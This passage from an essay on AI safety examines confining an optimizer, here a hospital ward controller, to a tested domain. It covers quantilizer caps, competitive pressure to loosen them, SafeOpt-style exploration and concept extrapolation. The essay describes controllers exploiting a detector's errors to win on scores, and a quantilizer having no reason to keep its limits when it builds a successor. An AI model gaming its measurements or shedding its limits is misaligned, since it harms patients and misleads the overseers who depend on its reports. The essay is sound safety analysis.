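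The restriction reduces performance more for some people than for others. Among people, testers will have the least evidence about newborns, patients who can't speak and those with rare conditions, and even less about animals or artificial minds. Some of these groups also have the fewest other ways to make their wants known.

A controller that must stay in the tested domain also has an incentive to avoid unfamiliar beings. If admitting a patient with a new kind of brain implant would take a hospital ward outside the domain, the easiest way for the controller to comply is to refuse her. The hospital can prevent this by having people decide admissions and switching to ordinary care whenever someone unfamiliar arrives, although the controller then temporarily can't use its detector.

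The loss from the restriction is harder to judge when an optimizer influences which beings come to exist. An optimizer restricted to familiar kinds of mind would never create a new kind, whether that kind would have had an excellent life or suffered in ways the detector couldn't recognize. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to create a happy being is a loss, since nobody misses out. Those who think it isn't will see this part of the restriction as mainly a benefit.

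### Rivals without the restriction

The competitive argument against the restriction has three steps:

1. An unrestricted optimizer gets better results than a restricted one.
2. Hospitals, customers or governments choose the optimizer with the better results.
3. Restricted optimizers therefore disappear, or their owners loosen the restriction until it no longer protects anyone.

Whether the first step is true depends on how often the unrestricted optimizer fails and how badly. Suppose a rival's controller doesn't search hard enough to find a misread state every night. On nights when it finds one, the result is worth 0, and on the other nights it achieves 0.95. The restricted controller achieves 0.81 every night, so the rival is better on average if it fails on fewer than about 15% of nights. But if a failure can kill someone, and the hospital values it at −100 instead of 0, the rival is better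 only if it fails on fewer than about 0.14% of nights.

The second step can hold even when the first is false, because buyers see scores and short track records rather than true values. A controller that fails once in 1,000 nights has a 90% chance of having no failures in its first 100. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment, the model with the higher training score wrote the worse code. If buyers compare only the detector's readings, a controller that exploits the detector's errors will beat one that doesn't.

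The pressure to loosen a restriction is especially strong when a single number controls it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a quantilizer's setting, q, as a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. If scores follow a normal distribution, reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average score by 0.91 standard deviations, and reducing it again to 0.001 adds only a further 0.70. Each reduction allows ten times as much risk. Managers see the higher scores in the next report, but the added risk may not become visible for years.

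Many tasks have familiar solutions, and for these the best state inside the tested domain is probably almost as good as the best state overall, so an unrestricted rival would have little advantage. For example, patients mostly need pain relief on time, a quiet room and somebody to talk to, and nurses have long known how to provide these. This argument is much weaker for a task such as finding a cure for a disease, since a familiar solution would already be in use.

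A hospital can use separate systems for the two kinds of task. A research system could propose new treatments, which doctors would test in ordinary clinical trials, and the ward's controller could use a treatment after it became familiar. This would be slower than letting the controller try new treatments itself. If a rival skips the trials and the public accepts the risk, the restricted hospital will fall behind, and only regulation or liability for harm would change that.

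### Enlarging the domain

The restriction reduces performance less as the domain grows. Before adding new states, the hospital needs to find out separately whether patients are safe in them and whether the detector reads patients correctly there.

The most direct way to widen the tested domain is to label more nights at its edge. If testers have covered temperatures up to 24 degrees, they can check the detector at 24.5. They learn most from cases where several plausible detectors disagree, as in KWIK learning. Marklund and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent should keep learning people's preferences while it acts, by accepting feedback, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and learning from what happens around it.

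The staff should choose at least some of the test cases themselves, because a controller that proposes the nights with the highest predicted readings will tend to pick nights that the detector overrates. The nurses will catch some of these errors when they label the nights, but if they make the same mistake as the detector, the hospital will add to the domain the states it was supposed to exclude.

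Repeated enlargements also increase the chance that one of them rests on a lucky series of tests. The hospital can allow for this by demanding more confidence each time. To keep the total chance of a wrong certification below 1%, it can allow the k-th enlargement a chance of

1% / (k · (k + 1))

because these chances add up to at most 1% however many enlargements there are. To support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, the first enlargement then needs about 5,300 clean tests and the tenth about 9,300. This is a modest increase, but the tests support only a low error rate. That may be enough for a quantilizer but not for a controller that always picks the highest score. If each enlargement has a 1% chance of including one badly overrated state, the chance that at least one such state is in the domain after 50 enlargements is about 39%, and such a controller will probably find it.

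Safe exploration deals with the danger of the tests themselves. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, starts from options that people know to be safe and tries a new option only if

(lowest plausible value of a known option) − L · (distance to the new option) ≥ (lowest acceptable value)

where L is the fastest rate at which the true value can change. Suppose a night at 24 degrees is worth at least 0.75, the hospital accepts nothing below 0.60, and the value changes by at most 0.1 per degree. The staff can then try any temperature up to 25.5 degrees. If the patients turn out to be at 0.70 or better there, the staff can go on to 26.5.

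As with the distance test, a few measurements can't establish L. SafeOpt also can't cross a bad region to reach a good one. For example, it would never try a treatment that makes patients miserable for two days and healthy afterwards. The values have to come from patients and doctors, since using the detector's own readings would assume the accuracy the staff are trying to test.

Sometimes the problem is that a familiar concept no longer has a clear meaning, rather than that measurements are lacking. Armstrong's later work on concept extrapolation addresses this case. In one of his examples, every smiling face in the training pictures has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". A program that is then shown a smiling face with the word "sad" on it should detect that it could have learned either of two concepts, work out both, and then ask people which one they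 meant or act in a way that is good under both.

Suppose that on every tested night on the ward, the things a patient asked for also calmed him. He then gets a device that lets him speak, and asks to discuss his prognosis with his daughter, which will upset him. "What he wants" can now be extended in two ways, to what he asks for or to what calms him. A detector that has learned only the second will keep his daughter away, while one that lists both can prompt the staff to choose which to follow.

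The list must include the right extension, and somebody must be able to recognize it. The patient himself can settle the question about his daughter. For a simulated patient or a new kind of mind, perhaps nobody knows which extension is right, and more examples of human patients won't settle it.

Growth is most dangerous when the controller's own behaviour becomes the new standard of what is ordinary. Suppose a quantilizer starts with a cap of 100 relative to the nurses, so it can make a choice at most 100 times as often as they did. After a year, the hospital uses the controller's choices as the new familiar distribution and keeps the cap at 100. The cap relative to the nurses is now 100 × 100 = 10,000. A bad choice that the nurses made once in 10,000 times could become as common as once in 100 in the first year, and the controller could make it every time in the second. *Embedded Agency*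 adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own limits when it improves itself or builds a successor.

The hospital can avoid this by always measuring the cap against choices that people made on their own. If nurses start taking patients into the garden because they have seen it go well, garden nights gradually become familiar without the hospital raising the cap. But nurses who work next to a controller every day may copy it, and the hospital would then have to find out whether they take patients into the garden because the patients like it or because the controller used to suggest it.
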